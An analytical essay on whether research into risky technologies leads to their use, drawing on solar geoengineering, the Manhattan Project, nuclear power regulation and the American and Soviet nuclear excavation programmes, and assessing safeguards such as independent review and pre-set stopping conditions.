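The philosophers Callies and Andow are not far apart in practice. Callies (2019), in *The Slippery Slope Argument against Geoengineering Research*, concludes that the argument cannot justify a moratorium but does show the need for regulation and oversight. They disagree mainly about who has to prove what. Callies expects opponents to show that research would lead to wrongful deployment before anyone bans it, whereas Andow thinks that before a serious programme begins, supporters should show that its governance would work, perhaps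 with exit ramps (stopping conditions set in advance).

### What blocking research achieved

If research makes use likelier, blocking research should help prevent use. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, examined SAI as part of a search for valuable technologies that could have been built but weren't. He estimates that SAI would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year after costs, yet none has tried.

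Heninger thinks governments have not used stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) because they will not do so until outdoor experiments have measured its risks. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so experiments rarely got public money, and environmental groups helped to stop the two that researchers had attempted since 2010. He concludes that "preventing research can prevent implementation." He finds two more common explanations insufficient. One is that SAI might weaken efforts to cut emissions, but he finds this effect hard to predict because governments' existing efforts are so far from rational. The other is that no global body governs SAI, but large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear.

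The word "can" makes this a modest claim, but one case still supports it only weakly. No government is known to have come close to deploying stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), so it is hard to tell whether the lack of experiments held anyone back. The lack of suitable aircraft could also explain why no one used it. And the estimate of trillions of dollars in benefits assumes that the risks are small, which the missing experiments were meant to test.

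If Heninger is right, his argument also undermines Bodansky and Parker's fear that a panicking government will deploy SAI untested, because a government that insists on outdoor experiments first is not that reckless. In the earlier example's terms, the chance of use without research would be low, so research would need large benefits to justify raising it. But Heninger believes that SAI is much less risky than letting climate change continue. If so, the campaigners prevented something useful, though the episode still shows that blocking research prevents use.

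AI Impacts reported in March 2023 that no outdoor SAI experiments were taking place. This was slightly out of date, because an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022. It has since launched many more and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. Harvard University gave up its long-delayed balloon experiment in 2024. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor SRM experiments, so public money is no longer as hard to find as Heninger described.

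None of this amounts to deployment, but it does suggest that opposition works best on researchers who need public money and approval. Harvard had an advisory committee and a reputation to protect, and protests were enough to halt its planned test flight in Sweden. Make Sunsets, by contrast, sought almost no permission. The researchers most easily stopped are probably also the ones most likely to publish unfavorable findings about the technology.

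### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first atomic bombs is the best-known case of scientists finishing a weapon after their original reason for building it had disappeared. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that new research on uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. Several leading physicists on the project had fled the Nazis or their allies, and the fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb was a strong reason to join.

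In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. They indicated that Germany was nowhere near making an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, recalled in his memoirs that he told an army officer this was wonderful because the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

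Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

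Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June a committee advising the secretary of war recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory completed the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck, which argued against this. The Franck Report predicted that a surprise attack would set off a nuclear arms race and make the world lose trust in the United States. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from other countries.

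Four senior physicists on the project told the committee on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee stood by its advice, and President Truman probably never saw the Franck Report. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

This resembles Andow's insensitive process. The written objection arrived after the committee had made its recommendation, and all the scientists who judged the alternative had helped build the bomb.

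But the United States also had an ordinary wartime motive to use the bomb. It was preparing to invade Japan in November 1945, and in March its bombers had burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people in a night. Leaders willing to do that would probably have used an atomic bomb however they got it. Officials overseeing the project had discussed a Japanese naval base as the first target as early as May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The government therefore still had a reason to build the bomb after the German threat disappeared, though many of the scientists had lost theirs.

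Momentum is a useful explanation only for what the war itself doesn't explain. The money spent on the atomic bomb project may have created some. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official who later became secretary of state, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and would face relentless investigation if it failed. This added pressure to produce a bomb, and perhaps to show what it could do. The attack on Nagasaki is better evidence of momentum, because it needed no new decision from Truman. The order of 25 July had already told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, when a third bomb was about a week away, Truman ordered that nobody should drop another without his express authority. Momentum seems to have sped up the bombing and reduced discussion of it, but a president could still halt it in a day.

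Countries at war do not always use the weapons they have. The United States had large stocks of poison gas in World War II and never used it against Japan, though some officers wanted to. Roosevelt had publicly promised to use gas only in retaliation. Nobody could make a similar public promise about the atomic bomb because it was secret.

The Manhattan Project made use possible, since nobody could have dropped an atomic bomb in 1945 without it. But it is a poor guide to research that aims to find out whether a technology is safe. From 1942 the US government was paying for a weapon, and most of the money went into factories. If the physicists had been working on a question whose answer might have been "no", the intelligence from Strasbourg that Germany was not close to a bomb would have been a better test of whether they could stop.

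### Momentum and expectation

Hughes explains momentum mostly by money, skills and physical plant. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how nuclear missiles became more accurate, gave more weight to belief. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) he argued that a technical trajectory persists partly because people expect it to. Engineers came to see ever greater accuracy as natural progress, so they and their funders invested in it, and the investment produced the accuracy they expected. Hughes's 1991 essay summarises earlier work in which MacKenzie showed that there were other options. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued accuracy because its staff were good at it, sometimes accepting lower reliability and higher cost, while other laboratories put reliability and cost first.

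If MacKenzie is right, a technology's momentum can disappear quickly when people stop believing in it. In the 1960s much of the aviation industry expected supersonic flight to become normal. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, most airlines dropped their options to buy Concorde, and passengers today fly no faster than they did sixty years ago.

Young quotes Chris Sacca, a billionaire who has invested heavily in solar geoengineering research, as putting the odds that some country will try reflecting sunlight at 100 per cent. A government that believes him has a reason to start its own programme, which would make his prediction more likely to come true. Critics who say research inevitably leads to deployment also encourage this belief. They might do better to argue that governments can stop after any experiment, and to press for rules that ensure they can.

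Changing expectations works best before anyone has built much. After the First World War, nobody at BASF expected wartime demand for nitrogen to return, but the company still had its plants and engineers.

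## The case that institutions decide the effect

The BASF managers who looked for new work for the idle plants also judged whether that work was worth its cost. The petrol project might have ended sooner if outsiders had judged it or the firm had set a spending limit beforehand. On the third view, research has no general tendency to promote or prevent use. Its effect depends on who pays for it, who decides on use, what gets published and what the sponsors promised before they began.

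Writers on both sides of the slippery-slope dispute come close to this view, since Callies wants regulation and Andow wants proof that governance works. In a 2021 review, Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry argue that SRM research is far from neutral, because the way funders and scientists set it up shapes which technologies they imagine, what targets they judge those technologies against, and which publics they expect to support or oppose them.

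It is easy to hold this view in a form that nobody could disprove. If a programme stops, its institutions must have been good, and if it carries on regardless, they must have been bad. A fair test needs conditions that an observer could check before knowing how the programme ended. Four seem most important:

1. The researchers do not gain from use.
2. A separate body decides on use.
3. The sponsors fix stopping conditions in advance.
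4. The researchers publish bad results.

If the view is right, programmes that meet more of these conditions should more often give up a technology when their own research gives strong reasons not to use it. A programme that met all four conditions but continued despite such findings would be evidence against the view, as would several programmes that met none and stopped promptly.

### How the conditions work

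In the example of the 1,000 risky options, research stopped reducing harm once the government used more than one in eight of the options researchers had condemned. Each condition should make a government less likely to ignore a bad finding, though each works differently.

People who will profit from use have a reason to call a bad finding provisional and ask for another test. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) discusses a possible way of carrying out SAI with engineered solid particles. Three of its four authors work for Stardust, which is developing such particles. One of them, Kushnir, argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision about SAI would need. He may well be right, but officials who relied on Stardust's results would have to decide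 how much to discount them.

Removing the profit motive still leaves some bias, because scientists who depend on grants may respond to a bad finding by proposing another study. That is less dangerous than pressing for deployment, but it can prolong a programme for years.

A separate body helps because the people who have to act on bad news about the work are then not the people doing that work. SAI has no such body at the international level. Contributors to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's briefing worried that no dedicated, binding international framework governs SRM research. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, reply that the field has more governance than its reputation as an "ungoverned space" implies, though most of the activity is in the Global North.

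Some proposals leave the judgement with researchers. O’Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, suggest that SRM researchers and their funders assess small experiments for scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. These criteria are a sensible way to choose between experiments, but they cannot settle whether the programme should continue because, as O’Loughlin and Visioni acknowledge, they presuppose that SRM research is worth pursuing.

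Stopping conditions set in advance prevent researchers from choosing the standard for failure after seeing the result. Without them, a team can nearly always argue that a disappointing test is a reason to run a better one.

Publication matters because a government cannot heed a warning it never receives. Suppose that in the example the researchers hide some of their bad findings, and the government assumes the options concerned passed and uses half of them. It still uses only 2% of the options it knows got bad findings. Research then does more harm than good once the researchers hide about 22% of the bad findings.

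Publishing results can also help others use the technology. In a 2025 letter to the Guardian that O'Loughlin and Visioni quote, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann warned that even small trials might develop a technology that someone else would deploy on a large scale. But the condition only requires researchers to publish their bad results with enough evidence for others to check them, which they could do without publishing a design for the equipment.

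Past experiments provide few clean tests of this. Jack Doughty's chapter on outdoor research examines three, including SPICE, a British project that planned to spray water from a balloon tethered a kilometre up. Its funders required the test to pass an outside review first. The reviewers asked for more work, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled the test, partly because of a patent application by people connected with the project. The review and the concern about private gain both seem to have had an effect, but campaigners were also protesting, and little was lost by cancelling a spray of water. A 2026 review of past SRM field experiments, which the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) summarises, found that governance had been inconsistent.

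### Nemet's exit ramps

Ethical codes can leave out stopping conditions. The five principles in Legal Planet's *An ethical framework for climate intervention research* (2024) include open funding, publication of results and independent review, but no rule about when to stop. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) raised the possibility of "exit ramps" for SRM research, alongside periodic assessment and revision of the programme. Gregory Nemet, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, centres his 2026 working paper on exit ramps.

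Nemet's dataset records how much material each proposed SAI activity would release. Scientists have proposed balloon flights that would release a few hundred grams, and engineers have drawn up plans for cooling the planet. The amounts in the dataset span ten orders of magnitude, but no proposal falls within the seven orders between the largest experiments and the plans for early deployment.

He sees three possible benefits in tests of intermediate size. Scientists might understand the atmosphere better, engineers could build the infrastructure and skills for deployment, and governments could practise governing deployment at a scale where surprises would do less damage. Opponents of research, however, fear that same infrastructure and those same skills. He wants a well-funded effort to find the most informative scale for a test.

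Some proposed equipment would serve for both tests and deployment. Solar Geoengineering Updates describes Roderick Hyde's design for a balloon-supported hose that would carry 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year to a height of 20 kilometres. One hose could supply field tests, and several could cool the planet. Intermediate tests might not need special equipment. In a set of slides, Wake Smith (2025) proposes releasing material at about 50 degrees latitude and an altitude of 13 to 16 kilometres, which the best business jets can reach. He says middle powers could do this, and concedes that it would strengthen the worry about a slippery slope.

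Nemet proposes that sponsors specify, before testing starts, the conditions under which a programme should not proceed, for example by listing the risks they would find unacceptable. It is hard to decide how binding these conditions should be. Flexible conditions let managers respond to things nobody foresaw, such as a new side effect or a sudden change in the climate, but managers under pressure can use the same freedom to explain away a bad result. Making the conditions binding would make that harder, but it may end a useful programme over a trivial breach or fail to cover a danger nobody had thought of.

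Sponsors could reduce this problem by making the conditions easy to tighten and hard to loosen. The programme's managers could add a reason to stop at any time, but only an outside body could remove one, and all testing would be suspended until it decided. This would still sometimes stop a programme that deserved to continue. Sponsors would also need some conditions that don't depend on bad findings, because tests may make deployment more likely whatever scientists learn from them. A limit on the number of aircraft, or on the tonnage they could deliver in a month, would address that danger more directly.

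The size of Nemet's gap is somewhat reassuring because it would leave many chances to stop. Suppose an early test reveals a serious flaw, and each later test is ten times larger than the one before. The programme would face seven decisions, one for each of six larger tests and one on deployment. If each decision had an independent 26% chance of ending the programme, the flawed technology would be deployed about one time in eight, which is the break-even point in the example.

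But seven reviews of one programme are hardly independent. If the argument that persuades the first panel persuades all the others, seven reviews are no better than one, and that one would have to stop the programme seven times out of eight. Later panels would also find it harder to stop the programme, because more money and time would already have gone into it. Reflective's SAI Research Roadmap, published in September 2026, has four phases with gates between them. The first three would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion. By comparison, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology puts all SRM research funding worldwide from 2007 to 2025 at around $340 million. If the phases ran one after another, they would take 10 to 22 years.

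*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) presents its roadmap as a way to find out whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly or should rule it out. But the fourth phase, "monitored cooling", looks a lot like the beginning of use. Ruling SAI out would mean stopping at a gate, perhaps after two decades of work and with modified aircraft ready to fly. A gate provides a way to stop only if someone has written down beforehand which results would end the work.

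### Nuclear power and human challenge trials

There is better evidence that a separate body can refuse permission when the stakes are high. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares Heninger's case study of geoengineering with case studies of nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

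Italy banned nuclear power. In the United States, according to AI Impacts, safety regulation made plants ten times more expensive to build. The group estimates that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year and caused thousands of deaths. Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route. Such trials have always been rare, apparently because of ethical concerns that hospital and university review boards enforce. AI Impacts counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018.

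AI Impacts thinks regulators can resist so much potential benefit partly because they get the blame if something they approve goes badly but little credit if it goes well. Nobody holds them to account for the benefits lost when they refuse something. The group doesn't know whether anyone designed this asymmetry or it is a side effect of politics, where blaming people is more rewarding than praising them.

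A regulator in this position would rarely approve a technology that researchers had condemned, as the third view requires, but it would also reject many that had passed. If the government in the example used a quarter of the options that passed instead of half, harmful use would fall from 46.4 to 26.4 in 1,000, but it would also give up 150 harmless options. The regulator would reduce harm mainly by permitting fewer technologies, without paying closer attention to research.

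Nuclear regulation may be an example of this. AI Impacts has the impression that most scientists do not support the American regulator's models of how radiation affects health. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high. This is close to the reverse of Hughes's momentum. It shows that institutions can slow a technology already in use, but it is little evidence of whether they would act on an unfavorable finding and allow the technology after a favorable one.

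AI Impacts also doubts that the pressure on these regulators was as strong as the totals suggest. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would be better public health, which no company can charge for. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra by selling their vaccines two months sooner. The temptation may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion, and AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Some money was still at stake, since replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. But a regulator would find it much harder to restrain a technology whose profits went to one determined company or ministry.

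### Social norms as a rival explanation

Social norms may be responsible for restraint that is credited to institutions. If Pfizer had broken the rules by infecting volunteers, AI Impacts suspects that the damage to its standing among doctors would have been worse than any fine, and might have put it out of business. Public anger at early challenge trials also helped create today's ethical standards. If norms do matter this much, review boards mostly enforce what people already believe, and a government that set up similar boards where people didn't share those beliefs would get much less restraint.

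The old taboo on geoengineering papers supports the rival explanation, because it held without any regulator to enforce it. Nuclear power offers some evidence that institutions matter more. AI Impacts points out that two countries, such as the United States and France, can have equally strong norms against breaking nuclear safety rules and still build very different numbers of plants because their rules differ. Institutions set those rules, and norms probably explain why companies follow them.

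Norms are also a crude way of responding to evidence. AI Impacts thinks the Chernobyl disaster was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as proof that nuclear power should be abandoned. That kind of restraint doesn't depend on research findings, so better research would do little to correct it if it were mistaken.

### When the sponsor removes the safeguards

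A government that sponsors a technology can dismiss the review panel, rewrite the stopping conditions or classify the results. This is a serious objection to the third view, and it is correct about any safeguard that depends on the sponsor's permission, including an outside evaluator whom an AI company can decline to invite back. A government is also most likely to remove safeguards in an emergency, when it most wants the technology, so a panel's good record in quiet years is weak evidence of what will happen in a crisis. Stopping conditions probably would not have halted the Manhattan Project in the spring of 1945.

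But a safeguard can be useful without being impossible to remove. In the example, a government that overrode one warning in ten would still do less harm than a government with no research. A safeguard's usefulness depends on how hard it is to override a warning, and that depends largely on who controls the safeguard. A minister who appointed a panel can replace it in an afternoon. Repealing a law takes a vote in the legislature, where opponents can object in public. No minister can dismiss a foreign government that has signed a treaty. Published findings are even harder to take back, which is a good reason to publish them as the work proceeds instead of saving them for a final report.

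This answer fails when the programme is secret. AI Impacts notes that governments will do things most people consider unethical if they think they can get away with it, and gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example. Legislators and foreign governments cannot defend a stopping condition in a programme they have never heard of, and its sponsors face no disapproval until somebody finds out.

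## Nuclear excavation in the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to dig with nuclear explosives. Americans argued about Project Plowshare in public from 1958 until the government closed it in the 1970s. The Soviet programme was much larger and mostly secret, and it lasted until 1988. The two programmes ran into some of the same problems, so comparing them helps to show whether unfavourable findings stop a technology from being used, and how much that depends on who hears about them.

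### Digging a channel with explosions

An explosive buried very deep leaves a sealed cavity underground. One buried nearer the surface lifts the ground into a dome, and hot gas bursts through and throws out the broken rock. Some of the rock falls back into the crater and the rest lands around the edge. If engineers bury several explosives in a row at the right spacing and fire them together, the craters join into a ditch with debris piled along both sides.

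In *Engineer Memoirs*, a US Army Corps of Engineers oral history, an officer who worked on the canal plans explains that the blast had to leave a clean hole deep enough for ships. This would save the cost of digging out and carting away the rock. Large explosives also moved each cubic yard far more cheaply than small ones, so planners favoured very large yields.

*The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of a US government report, states that a canal through Panama would have required about 250 explosions totalling 120 megatons, roughly 8,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Because of the predicted fallout, people would have had to leave an area of 16,000 square kilometres during the work and for several months afterwards. The number of explosions and the total yield may come from different plans. In *Status of the Interoceanic Canal Study*, a talk from January 1970, Groves, the general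 in charge of the engineering studies, listed 250 explosives for a route in Panama but gave 120 megatons as the total for a route in Colombia that needed only 150 explosives.

### Chariot and Sedan

Plowshare's first big project was Chariot, a harbour at Cape Thompson in north-west Alaska. Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore laboratory, began promoting it in 1958. According to ENR, a construction industry magazine, the original design called for four 100-kiloton explosives to cut the entrance and two one-megaton explosives to dig the basin. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) meant the project mainly as a trial for a canal across Central America.

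Residents of the Inupiat village of Point Hope, about 48 kilometres from the site, hunted caribou on the surrounding land and organised against the plan. Biologists at the University of Alaska complained that the AEC had no plans to study the ecology. The AEC then paid for 42 environmental studies, which filled 1,200 pages. Physics Today reports that the studies traced radioactivity from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and then to the people who ate the caribou. According to ENR, the AEC played down many of the findings and delayed the final report by several years, and three of the scientists lost their jobs.

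Meanwhile, the AEC tested nuclear excavation in Nevada in July 1962 by detonating a 104-kiloton explosive, named Sedan, 194 metres underground. The blast moved 12 million tons of earth and left a crater about 390 metres across and nearly 100 metres deep, which showed that the method could excavate on a large scale. But the dust cloud was twice the size the AEC had expected and, according to a history by Scott Kaufman that ENR quotes, dropped nearly five times as much fallout on and near the test site. The AEC shelved Chariot the next month.

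Willard Libby, a former AEC commissioner, later blamed the environmental studies. He said people had asked why the AEC was spending $3 million counting birds and animals if the test was safe. Christine Keiner's history *Deep Cut* (2020) argues that he had the order wrong, because public opposition had forced the AEC to widen the studies. Findings and protest seem to have strengthened each other at Cape Thompson. The ecologists who produced the awkward findings also had nothing to gain from a harbour. But the AEC dropped only the harbour and kept working towards the canal.

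### The test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It allowed underground explosions only if no radioactive debris left the country that set them off. This was a serious problem for excavation, which works by breaking through the surface. The AEC argued that only radioactivity above international health standards should count. John Kelly, who ran its peaceful explosions, maintained that the Russian text of the treaty was more lenient.

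The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saw Plowshare as a threat to their efforts to limit nuclear weapons. They persuaded President Johnson to postpone a cratering test called Cabriolet in 1966 and again in 1967, when Latin American governments were negotiating a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Earlier tests had not helped the AEC's case. One of them, Palanquin, threw debris about 2,500 metres into the air in 1965, and the cloud nearly drifted into Canada.

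The AEC finally fired Cabriolet in January 1968. It fired Buggy, a row of five nuclear charges that cut a ditch, in March, and Schooner in December. Schooner spread radioactivity beyond the test site, and the government never approved another cratering test.

### What the canal commission found

Congress created the Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission in September 1964, after deadly riots over American control of the Panama Canal. Its five members had to determine whether the United States could build a sea-level canal, without locks, and if so, where and how. Congress authorised $17.5 million and set a deadline of June 1968, then twice gave the commission more time and money.

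The commissioners spent most of the budget on the two remote routes that best suited nuclear explosives, Route 17 in eastern Panama and Route 25 in Colombia. By 1967 about 100 Americans and 250 Panamanians were working on Route 17, measuring rivers, tides and weather and studying what the local people ate. Other groups reported on defence, shipping, finance and foreign policy.

In 1964 Route 17 looked like the only canal that anyone could build for less than a billion dollars. Then drilling in the Chucunaque Valley, in the middle of the route, found a thick layer of clay shale, a weak rock of the kind that had caused landslides on the existing canal. Nuclear craters have steep sides. The crater from Danny Boy, a small 1962 test, had slopes of up to 45 degrees near the top (Coulombe 2019, *Searching for Stability*). The shale might need slopes as gentle as one in 14, or about four degrees.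 Groves thought nuclear explosives could produce slopes no gentler than about one in eight, and nobody had yet shown that they could do even that.

A 1960 study had dismissed the problem, claiming that the banks would be stable because they would settle at a natural angle. The officer in *Engineer Memoirs* says that the scientists knew nothing about slopes and that the army's engineers raised the matter as soon as they arrived. The commission consulted some of the country's leading soil experts, including Arthur Casagrande, who judged that craters in the shale would not hold.

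Groves therefore assumed that contractors would dig the valley in the ordinary way, which on its own would cost $1.8 billion. The estimates he gave in January 1970 were:

| Route | Method | Cost | People to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, Nicaragua and Costa Rica | Mostly nuclear | $3.5 billion | Over 250,000 |
| 17, eastern Panama | Nuclear, except in the shale | $2.9 billion | About 40,000 |
| 23, Panama and Colombia | Partly nuclear | About $3.0 billion | Not given |
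| 25, Colombia | Partly nuclear | $1.9 billion | Up to 20,000 |
| 10, west of the Canal Zone | Conventional | $2.7 billion | Not given |
| 14, along the existing canal | Conventional | $2.8 billion | Not given |

The shale had eliminated Route 17's advantage. Route 25 was still estimated to be $800 million cheaper than any conventional canal, but Groves refused to recommend it because the AEC had not finished the tests. The AEC had never made a crater with a megaton-range explosion, and Sedan was only about a thirtieth as powerful as the largest single charge planned for Panama. No one had shown that the method worked in waterlogged rock, or that a row of very large explosions would leave a smooth channel through hilly ground.

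In December 1970, the commission told President Nixon not to base canal policy on the expectation that nuclear excavation would become available. It recommended a conventional canal along Route 10 for $2.88 billion, but neither that canal nor a nuclear-excavated one was ever built.

Despite these findings, Groves told his audience that the government must fully develop nuclear excavation regardless of how the canal question was settled. He also wanted smaller and cleaner explosives for use near towns. Hughes and Jamieson would have recognised this pattern of using a disappointing result to justify a new line of work. But Groves was much more candid than most lobbyists, since he also told a room full of enthusiasts that their method was unproven.

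### Rubber stamp or honest inquiry

Critics said from the start that the commission would approve whatever the government had already chosen. The loudest critic was Dan Flood, a congressman who wanted to keep the existing canal under American control. He expected the commission to recommend converting that canal to sea level. When it chose a different route nearby, he said there had never been any doubt about the conclusion. Later writers have accused the commission of wasting millions and ignoring the biologists.

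Keiner defends the commission, mainly from the transcripts of its private meetings. These show that the members began with a strong bias towards a nuclear canal, which their final report opposed. Anderson, the chairman, said in July 1970 that the government had set them up "with the idea that we were going to dig a nuclear canal." Two colleagues admitted that they had favoured it too. The executive director, John Sheffey, had left the army for the job because he believed what Teller told him. In 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had advised them to assume that a new canal would be built. Raymond Hill, the member with the most experience of large water projects, said of their work that "we proved the opposite of what we expected."

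This is strong evidence on nuclear excavation, because the members had no audience to impress and were admitting a mistake. They also resisted pressure to carry on. In March 1970 Kelly told them that Soviet physicists had reported very stable slopes from explosions in clay shale. Hill replied that no explosion was old enough to show how well its slopes would last. The members had already declined to back Sturtevant, a 170-kiloton cratering test that the AEC wanted. Only Kenneth Fields, who had once worked for the AEC, was keen.

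They were less open with other people. They did not tell Panama about the shale, because the discovery would have weakened the American side in treaty talks that Anderson was leading. They also handled the biology badly. A sea-level canal would let marine species pass between two oceans that had been separate for millions of years. The commission had devoted $3 million to the effects of radiation, but it gave a research firm only about $214,000 to study the mixing of species and the National Academy of Sciences $50,000 to plan further research. The academy's panel called the canal a "gigantic experiment" and asked for a barrier to keep species apart. The commission gave environmental questions four pages and called the risk acceptable.

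Ernst Mayr, the biologist who chaired the panel, protested that the commission had described a danger he couldn't prove as minimal. With nuclear explosives, by contrast, the commission had treated missing data as a reason to hold back. The difference probably depends on who would suffer. Collapsing banks would have ruined the canal and embarrassed its builders, while invading species would mostly have harmed other people. The commission was honest about the flaw that threatened its own project, but a government would want more than that from researchers looking for harm to others.

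### How many proposals went ahead

Plowshare's supporters proposed far more than canals. In 1967 AEC consultants assured the agency that "no new technology that has ever become available to man has been rejected." *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs* (Beck, Edwards and King, 2011), an official catalogue, is the best record of what happened to the proposals. It covers 170 projects away from the Nevada test site, including some from a separate programme on detecting explosions.

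The catalogue has full entries for 46 projects that involved little or no fieldwork, and 36 of these were Plowshare proposals to use nuclear explosives. They included harbours, dams, a railway cutting and underground chambers for the sewage of Lake Tahoe. The AEC carried out none of the 36, which is unsurprising because Beck and colleagues left out the nuclear projects that went ahead. Their catalogue therefore can't give a success rate on its own. Plowshare conducted 27 nuclear tests, using 35 explosives, but only four of the tests took place outside Nevada, and none of those four was an excavation. Adding them to the 36 proposals gives a success rate of four out of 40, or one in ten. The true rate was lower, because the catalogue also has short entries for dozens of other proposals and lists unexecuted nuclear projects that got further than these 36.

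Many of these ideas were little more than sketches, so the low rate is weaker evidence of bad findings than it seems. The known reasons for dropping them vary. In Arizona, a study found that blasting rock for a dam with a nuclear explosive would cost $9.4 million, compared with $7.7 million by ordinary means, and might contaminate the water. In 1966, the AEC and a railway gave up a plan to blast a route through the mountains of southern California because of worries about the test ban and a deadline for finishing the new highway. A gas company withdrew from an underground storage project in Pennsylvania within three months of a hostile public meeting. Of these three plans, only the Arizona one was dropped because of evidence about the technology.

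### Why the Americans stopped digging

Historians disagree about the canal in much the same way. Coulombe writes that Keiner's earlier work and that of the geographer Scott Kirsch treated public relations as the main obstacle. He argues that unstable slopes mattered just as much, and points out that the commission thought the government could probably overcome the political objections if the method worked.

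The slopes explain why Route 17 failed, but not why Route 25 did, since it was mostly free of the shale and still looked cheapest. The commission rejected Route 25 because the AEC had not done the tests needed to show whether the canal would work. The test ban treaty was the main reason, though budget cuts during the Vietnam War also contributed. This fits Heninger's claim about SAI that preventing research can prevent use.

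The treaty would have mattered much less if the explosions had been clean. Sedan, Palanquin and Schooner each spread more radioactivity than the AEC had wanted, and the treaty gave officials outside the AEC a reason to act on those results. To some extent it provided a way out of Plowshare, although its drafters had not intended that and the program was already six years old when the treaty was signed.

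Panama and Colombia could also have refused. Officials in both countries opposed nuclear methods, and the treaty that later returned the Panama Canal barred the United States from using them there without Panama's consent. Protest probably mattered least for the canal, since the commissioners regarded environmentalists as a passing nuisance. These obstacles make it hard to credit the research with preventing use. It is harder still because the government did not build the conventional canal either, though the commission found it perfectly feasible.

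### The Soviet programme

*The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) reports that the Soviet Union set off 122 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988, using 128 explosives for 13 purposes. That is more than four times as many explosions as the United States conducted under Plowshare.

The Soviet program began in January 1965, when engineers fired a 140-kiloton explosive named Chagan in the bed of a small river at the edge of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The explosion left a crater about 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep, and workers let the river in to form a reservoir. Fallout reached Japan, and the United States asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the test ban treaty. The Soviet government replied that the explosion had been underground and that the amount of debris was insignificant. The AEC interpreted the treaty similarly,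 but the Soviet engineers had acted on their interpretation.

Soviet planners also wanted a canal to divert some of the Pechora's water, which flows north into the Arctic. The water would go south through the Kama and the Volga to the shrinking Caspian Sea. *Review of the Soviet program on nuclear explosives for the national economy*, an American survey from the period, mentions a proposed project needing about 250 explosions, almost certainly this canal. In March 1971 engineers fired three 15-kiloton explosives placed in a row near the planned route. The trench was about 700 metres long but only 10 to 15 metres deep, because the wet sand and gravel slumped back in. Fallout again crossed the border. Engineers fired no more explosives for the canal, though the government kept the wider plan to divert northern rivers until 1986.

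The trench slumped a year after Soviet physicists assured Kelly that their slopes were stable. This suggests that Hill was right to be cautious, though it doesn't prove the physicists wrong about clay shale, because the ground was different.

Most of the Soviet work took place deep underground. Over half of the explosions either created cavities in salt, for storing the liquid that comes up with natural gas, or sent out shock waves that geologists used to map deep rock. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (2000) reports that another 17% were attempts to get more out of oil and gas fields. In 1966 engineers used a nuclear explosion to squeeze shut a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been on fire for nearly three years. Some of these explosions count as practical use rather than just testing, a stage Plowshare never reached.

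In September 1971, a Soviet nuclear explosion for geological mapping near the Volga, north-east of Moscow, leaked radioactivity to the surface through a badly sealed shaft, but geologists kept ordering such explosions for another 17 years. Many of the cavities blasted for storage later shrank or flooded.

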